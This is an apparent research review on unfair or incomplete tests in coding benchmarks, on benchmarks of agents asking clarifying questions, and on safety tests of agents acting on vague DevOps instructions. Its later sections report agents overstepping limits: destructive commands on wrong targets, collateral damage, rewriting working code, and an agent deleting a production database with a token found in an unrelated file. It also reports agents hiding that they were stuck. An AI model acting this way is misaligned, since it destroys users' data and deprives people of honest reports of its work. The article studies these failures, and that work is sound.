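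To test the flags more directly, the researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, changing only requirements that the description left open. They accepted an edit only if at least one test still failed on the unrepaired code, the original fix passed, and patches that had resolved the task before still did. Finally, they reran 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. These patches had failed the original tests for the fix but had not broken anything else.

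Of these, 1,331 (61%) now passed. But weaker tests let more programs through even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers ran the same procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

| Tasks and instructions | Failed patches | Passed relaxed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the judges' explanations | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged, without the explanations | 2,186 | 49% |
| Not flagged, model may leave tests unchanged | 417 | 0% |
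| Not flagged, model must loosen something | 417 | 29% |

The 29% came mostly from five tasks. In four of them, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the relaxed tests had let faulty code through. The same probably happened with some of the 61%. In one flagged task, the issue asks the code checker Pylint to store its data under `~/.local/share`, but the original test requires a cache directory. None of the 30 submissions resolved the task under the original test, while all 30 passed the relaxed one. But the relaxed test accepts almost any path that names Pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue doesn't request.

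Another weakness is that the same model loosened the tests and served as one of the two judges. It relaxed most of the flagged tests and left the others alone, but this partly repeated its own judgments about which tests to flag.

Even so, overspecified tests seem to explain a good share of the failures at the top of the leaderboard. The 30 submissions failed about 3,840 times in total. About 63% of those failures were on flagged tasks, which make up 23% of the benchmark, and about 35% were patches that passed after the tests were relaxed. If all of these patches were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound.

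### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, had already found similar problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular fix, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description doesn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

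The 59.4% is a share of the tasks the engineers reviewed, which excluded the 362 that o3 solved reliably. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified.

In one case, the issue is a request for Pylint's diagram tool to use Python's type hints. The test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails before the test runs. In another case, developers made one change that fixed three problems with a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three problems, but the task description covers only one.

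A user who wants a better diagram doesn't care what an internal function is called. The two other SymPy problems, however, were real, and someone presumably wanted them fixed, but a system given only the description had no indication that it should fix them.

A model can also pass such tests because it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One Django task requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. Passing such tests may therefore be as weak a sign of a model's ability as failing them.

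OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing Pro. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

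This is close to the 35% from Aggarwal and Hu, but OpenAI's figure also includes misleading descriptions and tests that are too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from the library catalogue OpenLibrary. The description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two, so a program that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

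In its audit of Verified, OpenAI used the term "wide" for tests that checked undescribed functionality, but in its audit of Pro it called the same fault an "underspecified prompt". Both names are accurate, because the fault is a mismatch between the tests and the task description, and a benchmark's creators can fix it by changing either one.

### Lower estimates and tests that are too weak

Other audits found fewer unfair tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the original benchmark. In 10% of them, the description lacked necessary information. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, analysed all 500 Verified tasks by hand and found that the issue didn't match the developers' change in 68 (13.6%). Only one of these tasks had a test that required exact wording the issue didn't give. In that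 task, from the astronomy library Astropy, the issue asks for an error that names the missing columns, but the test requires one particular sentence.

Their rules explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer asked for the missing information or if the later discussion changed the request. But a maintainer who is about to write the fix has no reason to ask about the wording of their own error message. The count of one also looks too low, since the Django widget's "0-0-0" is an exact value that the issue doesn't give either.

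The strongest evidence against a high estimate comes from project maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. If 35% of all failures were correct, one might expect nine or ten such tasks.

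The maintainers also judged code quality, though, and accepted only about a third to a half of the patches that passed the tests. If they were equally strict with correct patches that failed, the expected number falls to between three and five. The observed count of one is still below that range, but the sample covers only three projects and is too small to be conclusive. The result does suggest that the true share of wrongly rejected patches is below the upper bound from Aggarwal and Hu.

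METR's result also points to the opposite fault, tests that accept bad code. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed all of Verified's tests, and rejected 26.8% of those patches. That figure may be too high, because a new test counted if the original fix passed it and the agent's patch failed, so some of the new tests may themselves demand arbitrary details.

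Weak tests have the opposite effect on experiments with descriptions. If a requirement that no test checks is missing from the description, the score stays the same even when the program fails to meet it. Fixing only the overspecified tests would therefore make systems look better than they are.

### Gaps in MBPP and LiveCodeBench

The simpler benchmarks also have incomplete descriptions. Akli and colleagues ran SpecValidator, the small classifier they had trained on damaged descriptions, on 456 unaltered ones. It flagged 83: none of the 40 from HumanEval, 33 of the 197 from MBPP and 50 of the 219 from LiveCodeBench. Three researchers read the 33 MBPP descriptions and agreed that 24 lacked necessary information. One describes a function to "filter a dictionary based on values" but omits the condition. Another requires the "peak element" of an array, which could be the largest value or any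 value larger than its neighbours, and doesn't specify whether to return the value or its position.

The 24 confirmed cases are about 12% of the MBPP descriptions in the sample. The LiveCodeBench problems were too long and complex for the same review, so Akli and colleagues relied on test results. They described pass@1 on the flagged tasks as near zero.

Their own counts contradict this. The failure rates they cite, 90.9% for MBPP and 98.0% for LiveCodeBench, are the shares of flagged tasks that at least one of the ten models failed. The models' average pass@1 was 39% on the flagged MBPP tasks and 46% on the whole benchmark. For LiveCodeBench, it was 24% on both the flagged tasks and the whole benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 70% of the flagged LiveCodeBench tasks (35 of 50), compared with 51.1% overall.

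Low scores would have been weak evidence of incomplete descriptions anyway, because hard tasks have low scores even with complete descriptions. The manual review of MBPP is good evidence that the classifier can find real gaps, but there is hardly any such evidence for LiveCodeBench.

### What remains of the deletion experiments

The objection that the deletion experiments are unfair has a good reply. A user who forgets to write "ascending" still wants ascending order, and a program that sorts the other way is useless to them, even if the description allows it. Tests written before the deletion measure whether the user gets the intended program, so a low score after a deletion is not evidence that the model misread the description.

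Comparing clean and damaged versions of the same task also cancels part of the fault. Let a be the probability that a program happens to match the arbitrary details in the tests, and let r be the probability that it is right in every other respect. If the two are independent and the damage changes only r, then

measured loss = a × r(clean) − a × r(damaged) = a × (r(clean) − r(damaged)).

Suppose damage lowers r from 80% to 60% and a is 0.5. The measured scores are then 40% and 30%, so the measured loss is 10 percentage points when the real loss is 20. The relative loss is a quarter in both cases, which makes it the better measure when tests are unfair in this way.

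The calculation fails if the edit also removes a detail that matters only to the tests, because *a* then falls too. How much of the evidence still holds depends on what each experiment removed.

The single deletions by Akli and colleagues mostly removed things a user would care about, such as a sorting rule or a numeric limit, so most of the 8 to 15 points lost on HumanEval probably reflect code that would not do what the user wanted. Some deletions concerned the output format, which is more often arbitrary.

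The incomplete descriptions by Larbi and colleagues are harder to defend because some also omit the function's name and inputs. A program that expects its inputs in a different form from the tests fails even when its logic is right, though a user could often call it differently.

*RealSWE* falls in between. It compares versions of the same task, but some of the test-based requirements it removed from the Pro tasks may be details no user would miss.

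The comparison also doesn't correct for memorised tasks. Larbi and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a clean description from its training data but not the damaged version. Part of the drop in performance would then come from lost familiarity, which wouldn't affect a user with a new task.

To help separate these effects, Aggarwal and Hu propose adding the missing requirement to a flagged task's description, leaving the tests unchanged, and measuring how many more agents pass. To show which gains matter to a user, someone would still have to judge whether the user wanted each added requirement or the test merely checked for it.

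## Experiments in which the system may ask questions

A user who forgot to write down a requirement can usually still supply it, so a system that asks could avoid much of the damage from a poor description. Researchers test this with one basic design. They take a task with a complete description, hide some of the requirements, and let the system question a simulated user, normally another language model that has the full text. They then compare three scores on the same hidden tests: N for code written with no questions, Q for code written after questions, and F for code written from the full description. The share of the loss that questions recover is

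gap closed = (Q − N) / (F − N).

Some papers report Q / F instead, which gives a higher figure because it includes every task the system would have solved by guessing. If a system scores 50% without questions, 60% with questions and 70% with the full description, Q / F is 86%, but the questions close only half of the gap between 50% and 70%.

The design goes back to HumanEvalComm, a version of HumanEval in which Jie Wu and Fatemeh Fard added defects to the task descriptions to see whether models would ask about them. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored lower on HumanEvalComm than on HumanEval. A model trained to ask questions had a good-question rate of 52%, more than twice that of the untrained models. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that HumanEvalComm doesn't label the information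 missing from each task, which makes it hard to tell what kinds of gap a model overlooks.

### Small programming tasks

To build ClarifyCodeBench, two doctoral students on its team deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. For each deletion, they wrote the question a model should ask and its answer. At every turn, the model must either ask exactly one question or write the final code. GPT-4o judges whether a question matches one the students wrote. If it does, the model receives the deleted information. Otherwise, it is told that there is no ambiguity on that point.

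Fang and colleagues score the questions in two ways. The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) rewards asking the right questions early. Let hᵢ be 1 if question i concerns a listed gap that has not come up before, and 0 otherwise. For n questions and K gaps,

TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to n] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to min(n, K)].

If a problem has two gaps and the model asks two questions, of which only the second addresses a gap, its score is 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks about one of three gaps and then starts coding gets a perfect 1, because the divisor includes only as many questions as the model asked.

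Optimal round adherence (ORA) makes up for this by penalising models that stop too early or too late. It compares the number of rounds r with the ideal number R, which is one round per gap plus one for the code:

ORA = exp(−(r − R)² / (2σ²)), with σ ≈ 0.425R.

The score is 1 when the model asks the ideal number of questions and 0.5 when it is off by half that number. The problems had 1.65 gaps on average.

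| Model | Questions per problem | TKQR | ORA | pass@1, may ask | pass@1, complete description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
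| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

Even when they could ask questions, all the models scored 8 to 20 points lower than they did with the complete description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly wrote code straight away, and reasoning didn't make it ask more. Gemini asked more questions than there were gaps in the description, but many of its questions weren't about those gaps. The best model asked about the gap 30% of the time when a problem had one, and about both gaps 8% of the time when it had two.

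Some of these failures have little to do with whether the model asks questions, though. In one published example, a stack starts with 100 cards, each bearing a zero, and the program handles at most 100 operations that add or remove a card. The students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack never runs out, but this follows from the two numbers, so there was nothing to ask about. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, although the description still mentioned the 100 cards. An answer from a user would not necessarily have prevented this misreading.

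In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) found that systems asked much better questions. They made three versions of each of 750 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench: one without the goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. Their main measures are key question coverage, the share of the user's hidden intentions that the questions address, and missing premises recall, the share of missing conditions that the system has clarified by the end of the conversation. A third measure, average turns to clarify, is the average turn at which the system clarified those conditions.

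GPT-5-Coder covered 87% of the hidden intentions in its first reply. It recovered 95% of the missing conditions over a whole conversation, at turn 1.5 on average. Qwen2.5-Coder was the slowest, averaging 2.4 turns.

ClarEval scores the clarification questions in a model's reply, and all of its tasks are defective, so asking is always right. Its coverage formula also doesn't penalize long lists of questions. ClarifyCodeBench, by contrast, lets the model skip the questions and write code. Together, the results suggest that models can often think of the right question but don't often decide to ask it.

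Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, a blog post on ClarEval and a related paper, reports a pass@1 of 8.9% on ClarEval's ambiguous descriptions and 89.0% after full clarification. That 80-point gap reflects ClarEval's edits more than the effect of ordinary omissions. A description without its goal leaves very little to program, whereas deleting a single requirement from HumanEval lowered models' scores by 8 to 15 points in the experiment by Akli and colleagues.

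### Agents in existing projects

An agent working in a real project can look for missing information before it asks the user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mostly by removing code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the original issue, and was given the names of the files that needed changes.

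When the prompt required the models to ask questions, all six did significantly better than without questions, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages are Q / F, so each model closed a smaller share of the gap. Asking questions also raised Claude Sonnet 4's average number of steps from 65 to 75.

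Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used the same kind of task but left the decision to ask to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 61.2% of the tasks when a single agent did everything. It resolved 69.4% when a second agent watched the work for signs of missing information while the first one wrote the code. Vaughan gives the other two scores, 54.8% without questions and 70.4% with the full issues. The single agent therefore closed 41% of the gap and the pair closed 94%. (The second agent also adds computation, which may explain part of the gain.)

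The pair was also good at choosing when not to ask. On the 31% of tasks where it asked nothing, it resolved 76.9%, about one task fewer than an agent that couldn't ask (77.6%). With Kimi K2.6 as the model, the pair reached the same overall score of 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged almost nine questions, compared with three for Claude.

These results are encouraging, but agents could resolve more than half of those tasks without asking anything. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used tasks that were nearly impossible to solve by guessing. They put three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions into each of 300 tasks, half from SWE-bench Pro and half requests for database queries. They kept a task only if agents that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in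 at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Software, full information | Software, may ask | Database, full information | Database, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

The drops are so steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve the task. If a task had four gaps, an agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each one would ask about all of them only 41% of the time. The scores don't predict how often agents fail on ordinary requests, where, as *RealSWE* showed, a sensible guess is often right. HiL-Bench is more informative about requests where the missing value could be almost anything, such as how short a racing driver's pit stop must be to count as "quick".

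Many of the gaps weren't visible in the description. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the description. An agent that has to ask all its questions before looking at anything will therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

### New software for a client

Missing requirements also made results much worse in *SWE-Clar*, a benchmark that Li and colleagues based on 100 paid jobs from Upwork. In its standard procedure, the agent reads the incomplete request and the client's files, then questions a simulated client, with no limit on the conversation's length. A separate model reviews the client's replies before the agent sees them. Once the agent ends the conversation, it builds the software without further contact.

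The experiment also tests what the agent has understood by copying its context at the end of the conversation and questioning the copy. Across the 100 tasks, the copies answer 512 questions, each about one requirement. The original agent writes the code without seeing these questions, so they can't give it hints.

| Model | Tasks passed | Understanding score | Requirements met by the code | Cost per task |
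|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% | $0.10 |

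A task counts as passed only if the software passes every test, which is why GPT-6 Astra could meet 88.5% of the requirements and still fail a third of the tasks. The order at the top is uncertain because the confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra (58% to 76%) and Claude Opus 5 (53% to 72%) overlap. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tasks and tests, which might favour it, although two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency.

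Li and colleagues measured the value of asking with two of the cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with them and 75% with the complete requirements, so the gap closed is

(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43 / 69 = 62.3%.

GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39% to 71%, which is 51.5% of its gap.

These figures come from agents that were instructed to ask about critical details, including how the client would start the program and what its inputs and outputs would be. The tests depend on these details. An agent without such instructions might ask far less, and would then close less of the gap.

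Even with the instructions, the agents stopped asking questions too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The code met far more of them than that, so the agents must have worked out many of the others from partial answers, the client's files and guesswork.

The results were much worse when the agents could keep asking questions while they coded. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. The drop can be reconciled with HiL-Bench, where most gaps emerged only during the work, because the SWE-Clar agents could inspect the client's files before and between questions. Both results fit an agent that explores first, then asks, then writes code. Questions in the middle of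 a task don't always do harm. According to Vaughan, the successful pair of agents in *Ask or Assume?* asked 43% of its questions in the middle phase.

### Four ways for the exchange to fail

An agent may not notice that anything is missing, may ask about the wrong thing, may misunderstand the right answer, or may understand it and still write the wrong code. The available figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be added up, but they give some idea of where most requirements get lost.

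Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents notice when an issue lacks information by randomly giving them either the full issue or a shortened one. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask questions if anything was unclear, and a stronger prompt told it questions were critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a shortened issue and how often it asked about a full one.

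| Model | Neutral: didn't ask when it should | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: didn't ask when it should | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

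Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the stronger prompt. Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything, DeepSeek-v2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. The test should have been easy, since the shortened issues looked quite different from the full ones. But it counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would count as not asking.

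Newer models still have this problem. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for choosing questions. With GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models, the method did better on ClarifyCodeBench than two methods that leave the decision to the model. The paper describes such methods as often missing necessary questions.

An agent can also detect that information is missing and not tell the user. Trinh and colleagues classified Claude Opus 4.6's failures in HiL-Bench. In 45% of the failures they labeled "alignment", the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This is worse for a user than a bad question, because the problem isn't visible in the finished work.

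When agents did ask questions on HiL-Bench's software tasks, only 26% to 57% of the questions concerned a real gap, and together they covered only 24% to 36% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues combine the two shares into an F1 score, so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that asked 50 questions and uncovered four of a task's five gaps would score only 14.5%.

The models that asked better questions in *Ambig-SWE* read the code first. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder six, yet they obtained almost the same amount of information. Qwen and DeepSeek started asking immediately, and some of their questions were about details they could have found in the code.

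Misunderstanding the client's answers is less common. Li and colleagues checked what the agent wrote about requirements that the simulated client had fully explained. Depending on the model, 2.8% to 6.4% of the agent's answers were wrong, and another 2.4% to 14.9% left out something important.

For 6.1% to 7.8% of all 512 requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed the matching test. In one task, the program was supposed to report an error for malformed data and return an empty result for a valid but empty history. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this correctly, but its code began by converting the input to a list. That turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program never reported the error.

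Noticing gaps and asking about them therefore seem to be the larger problem, at least for agents with no special instructions. Training can improve both. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned more than a list of typical gaps.

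### What asking costs

Each question interrupts someone, so asking is worthwhile if the expected harm from a wrong guess is greater than the harm from the interruption. None of these benchmarks measures either harm. Their scores use a fixed trade-off instead. The F1 score in HiL-Bench, for example, gives useless questions and missed gaps the same weight. That weighting would favor too many questions for a developer who can undo a wrong guess in seconds and too few for a client who sees the software only at the end.

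The simulated users are also unusually helpful, since they reply at once and nearly always know the answer. In HiL-Bench each gap has one correct resolution, while a real user may not have decided yet. In *Ambig-SWE*, DeepSeek-v2 resolved 13.2% of the tasks where it had asked the user which files to change and 4.6% of the others, but a person who reports a bug often doesn't know which files are involved. DeepSeek also asked for technical details that the reporter didn't know, and those questions yielded no information.

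Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by having 16 developers read replays of their own sessions and mark each of the simulated user's replies.

The client in SWE-Clar sometimes gave wrong answers even though it had the full specification. The reviewing model sent back the client's replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and about 300 of the original replies were wrong (nearly 7% of the total). Nobody checks a real client's answers like this before they reach the agent, so the 62.3% is probably optimistic for this reason too.

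### How often deployed agents ask

In the SWE-chat logs, coding agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on about 500,000 sessions, reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures that the software company Cosmic JS took from Anthropic's study. The 16.4% covers only those tasks, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the 3% for all turns. The two sources also used different models to identify questions.

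Anthropic found that 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. More were to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Claude classified the stops itself, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

In one project's logs, an agent's questions were quite different from those in the benchmarks. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines sessions in which a developer and several agents tried to speed up low-level code for graphics processors. Claude Code asked the developer 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. Those 24 were at least partly about whether the work was finished, so a raw count of questions can overstate how careful an agent is about requirements.

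Usage data also can't show how often an agent should have asked a question but didn't. Counting those cases requires knowing what each user wanted but left out, and there is usually no record of that outside an experiment.

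## When agents act on imprecise instructions: safety tests and incidents

When a model only writes a program, someone can test or read it before using it. A coding agent with access to a live system can run commands based on a guess. If a user asks it to delete "the old branch" and two branches fit, a wrong guess removes somebody's work before any test can catch the mistake. Pass@1 counts every wrong guess as one failed task, but the harm from a wrong action depends on what the command changed and whether anyone can undo it.

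### UnderSpecBench

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go wrong in this way. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks from DevOps (the work of releasing software and keeping it running), such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

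The researchers varied the instruction for each task in three ways:

- **Clarity of intent** has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, while the others strip away context and add hints that the system is live.
- **Certainty of target** also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Reach of consequences** has two levels. The instruction places the action either on a contained development system or on a shared or production system, the one that real users depend on.

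This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The researchers wrote the fully explicit version by hand and made the other 31 by substituting phrases. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

The agents worked in isolated containers with the real version control program Git and simulated versions of heavier services. Confirmation prompts were off, so every command took effect immediately.

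A script compared the system's state before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. It has a wrong target if the agent changed some other object, and excessive scope if the agent did more than the task needed, for example by using too broad a command on the right object. Ji and colleagues count a run as crossing a boundary if it has either fault or both.

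| Agent and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, out of runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

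Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed a boundary. The paper's abstract has only "runs" where the introduction has "acted runs", but the results match the introduction. With Claude Code, for example, the agent acted in 48.4% of runs (21.4% + 27.0%) and crossed a boundary in 27.0%, which is 55.8% of the runs in which it acted. Out of all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% crossed a boundary.

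DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked questions. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first.

The next table shows the outcomes at the two ends of each scale, as a share of the runs in which the agent acted. Each row averages over all levels of the other two scales.

| Instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
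|---|---|---|---|
| Target uniquely named | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target least certain | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained consequences | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Far-reaching consequences | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Uncertainty about the target caused by far the most harm. This is partly a result of the test design, because most guesses have to be wrong when several objects fit the description and only one counts as right. The agents could have avoided these mistakes by not acting, but the share of runs in which they acted, averaged over the five set-ups, fell only from 66% when the target had a unique name to 50% when it was least certain. Users can prevent much of this harm by naming the exact branch, file or server.

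Agents acted almost as often when the consequences were far-reaching (56% of runs) as when they were contained (58%). That isn't always a fault, since a user who clearly names a production server presumably wants the agent to change it. It's worrying when the target is also unclear, but these averages include both clear and unclear targets.

When agents didn't act, they rarely refused outright (at most 2.5% of runs). They asked questions more often as the target became less certain, probably because "which branch?" is an easy question to form. The software around the model also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

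Excessive scope was most common in tasks that change shared machinery. It occurred in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14% to 38% elsewhere. A change to a shared routing rule affects more than the service the user named. (The 77% is rough, because the paper gives the number of infrastructure tasks as seven in one place and three in another.)

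Ji and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test of unsupervised agents and don't offer the rates as a forecast. Real operators would have more context, and confirmation prompts would stop some of the bad commands. But the researchers also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may well approve a harmful deletion too.

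### Damage from agents that complete the task

UnderSpecBench tested no leading models. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 150 tasks. Each task has one test that checks whether the agent did the job and another that checks for a particular kind of damage.

In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of `file2.txt` to `file1.txt` and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying `file2.txt` after the merge. The user hadn't asked it to empty the file, but hadn't said to keep its contents either.

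On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but they completed only 37% without causing the damage. These rates are not a good guide to ordinary requests, because the researchers searched for harmless-looking wording that led weaker agents to complete the task and cause damage, and kept only the tasks where the search succeeded. The result shows that the same wording often leads stronger models to cause damage too, and that completing a task is poor evidence that an agent broke nothing else.

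Outdated standing instructions can lead agents to break working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines projects whose AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for agents, contradicts the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. Codex CLI also stopped rewriting it after the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code.

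### Deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single API call to the hosting provider Railway removed the database and all the backups on the same storage volume.

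The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. According to an account on bubbles.town, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The token had been created for managing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, without confirmation. Railway later recovered the data.

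Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an underspecified instruction, because nothing in the instruction enforced the limit to staging. The request also seems to have left out what the agent should do if its credentials failed. Adding "Stop and ask me if you can't log in" might have prevented the deletion. But few people would think to forbid an agent from searching unrelated files for a token, and no instruction can list every action the agent should avoid.

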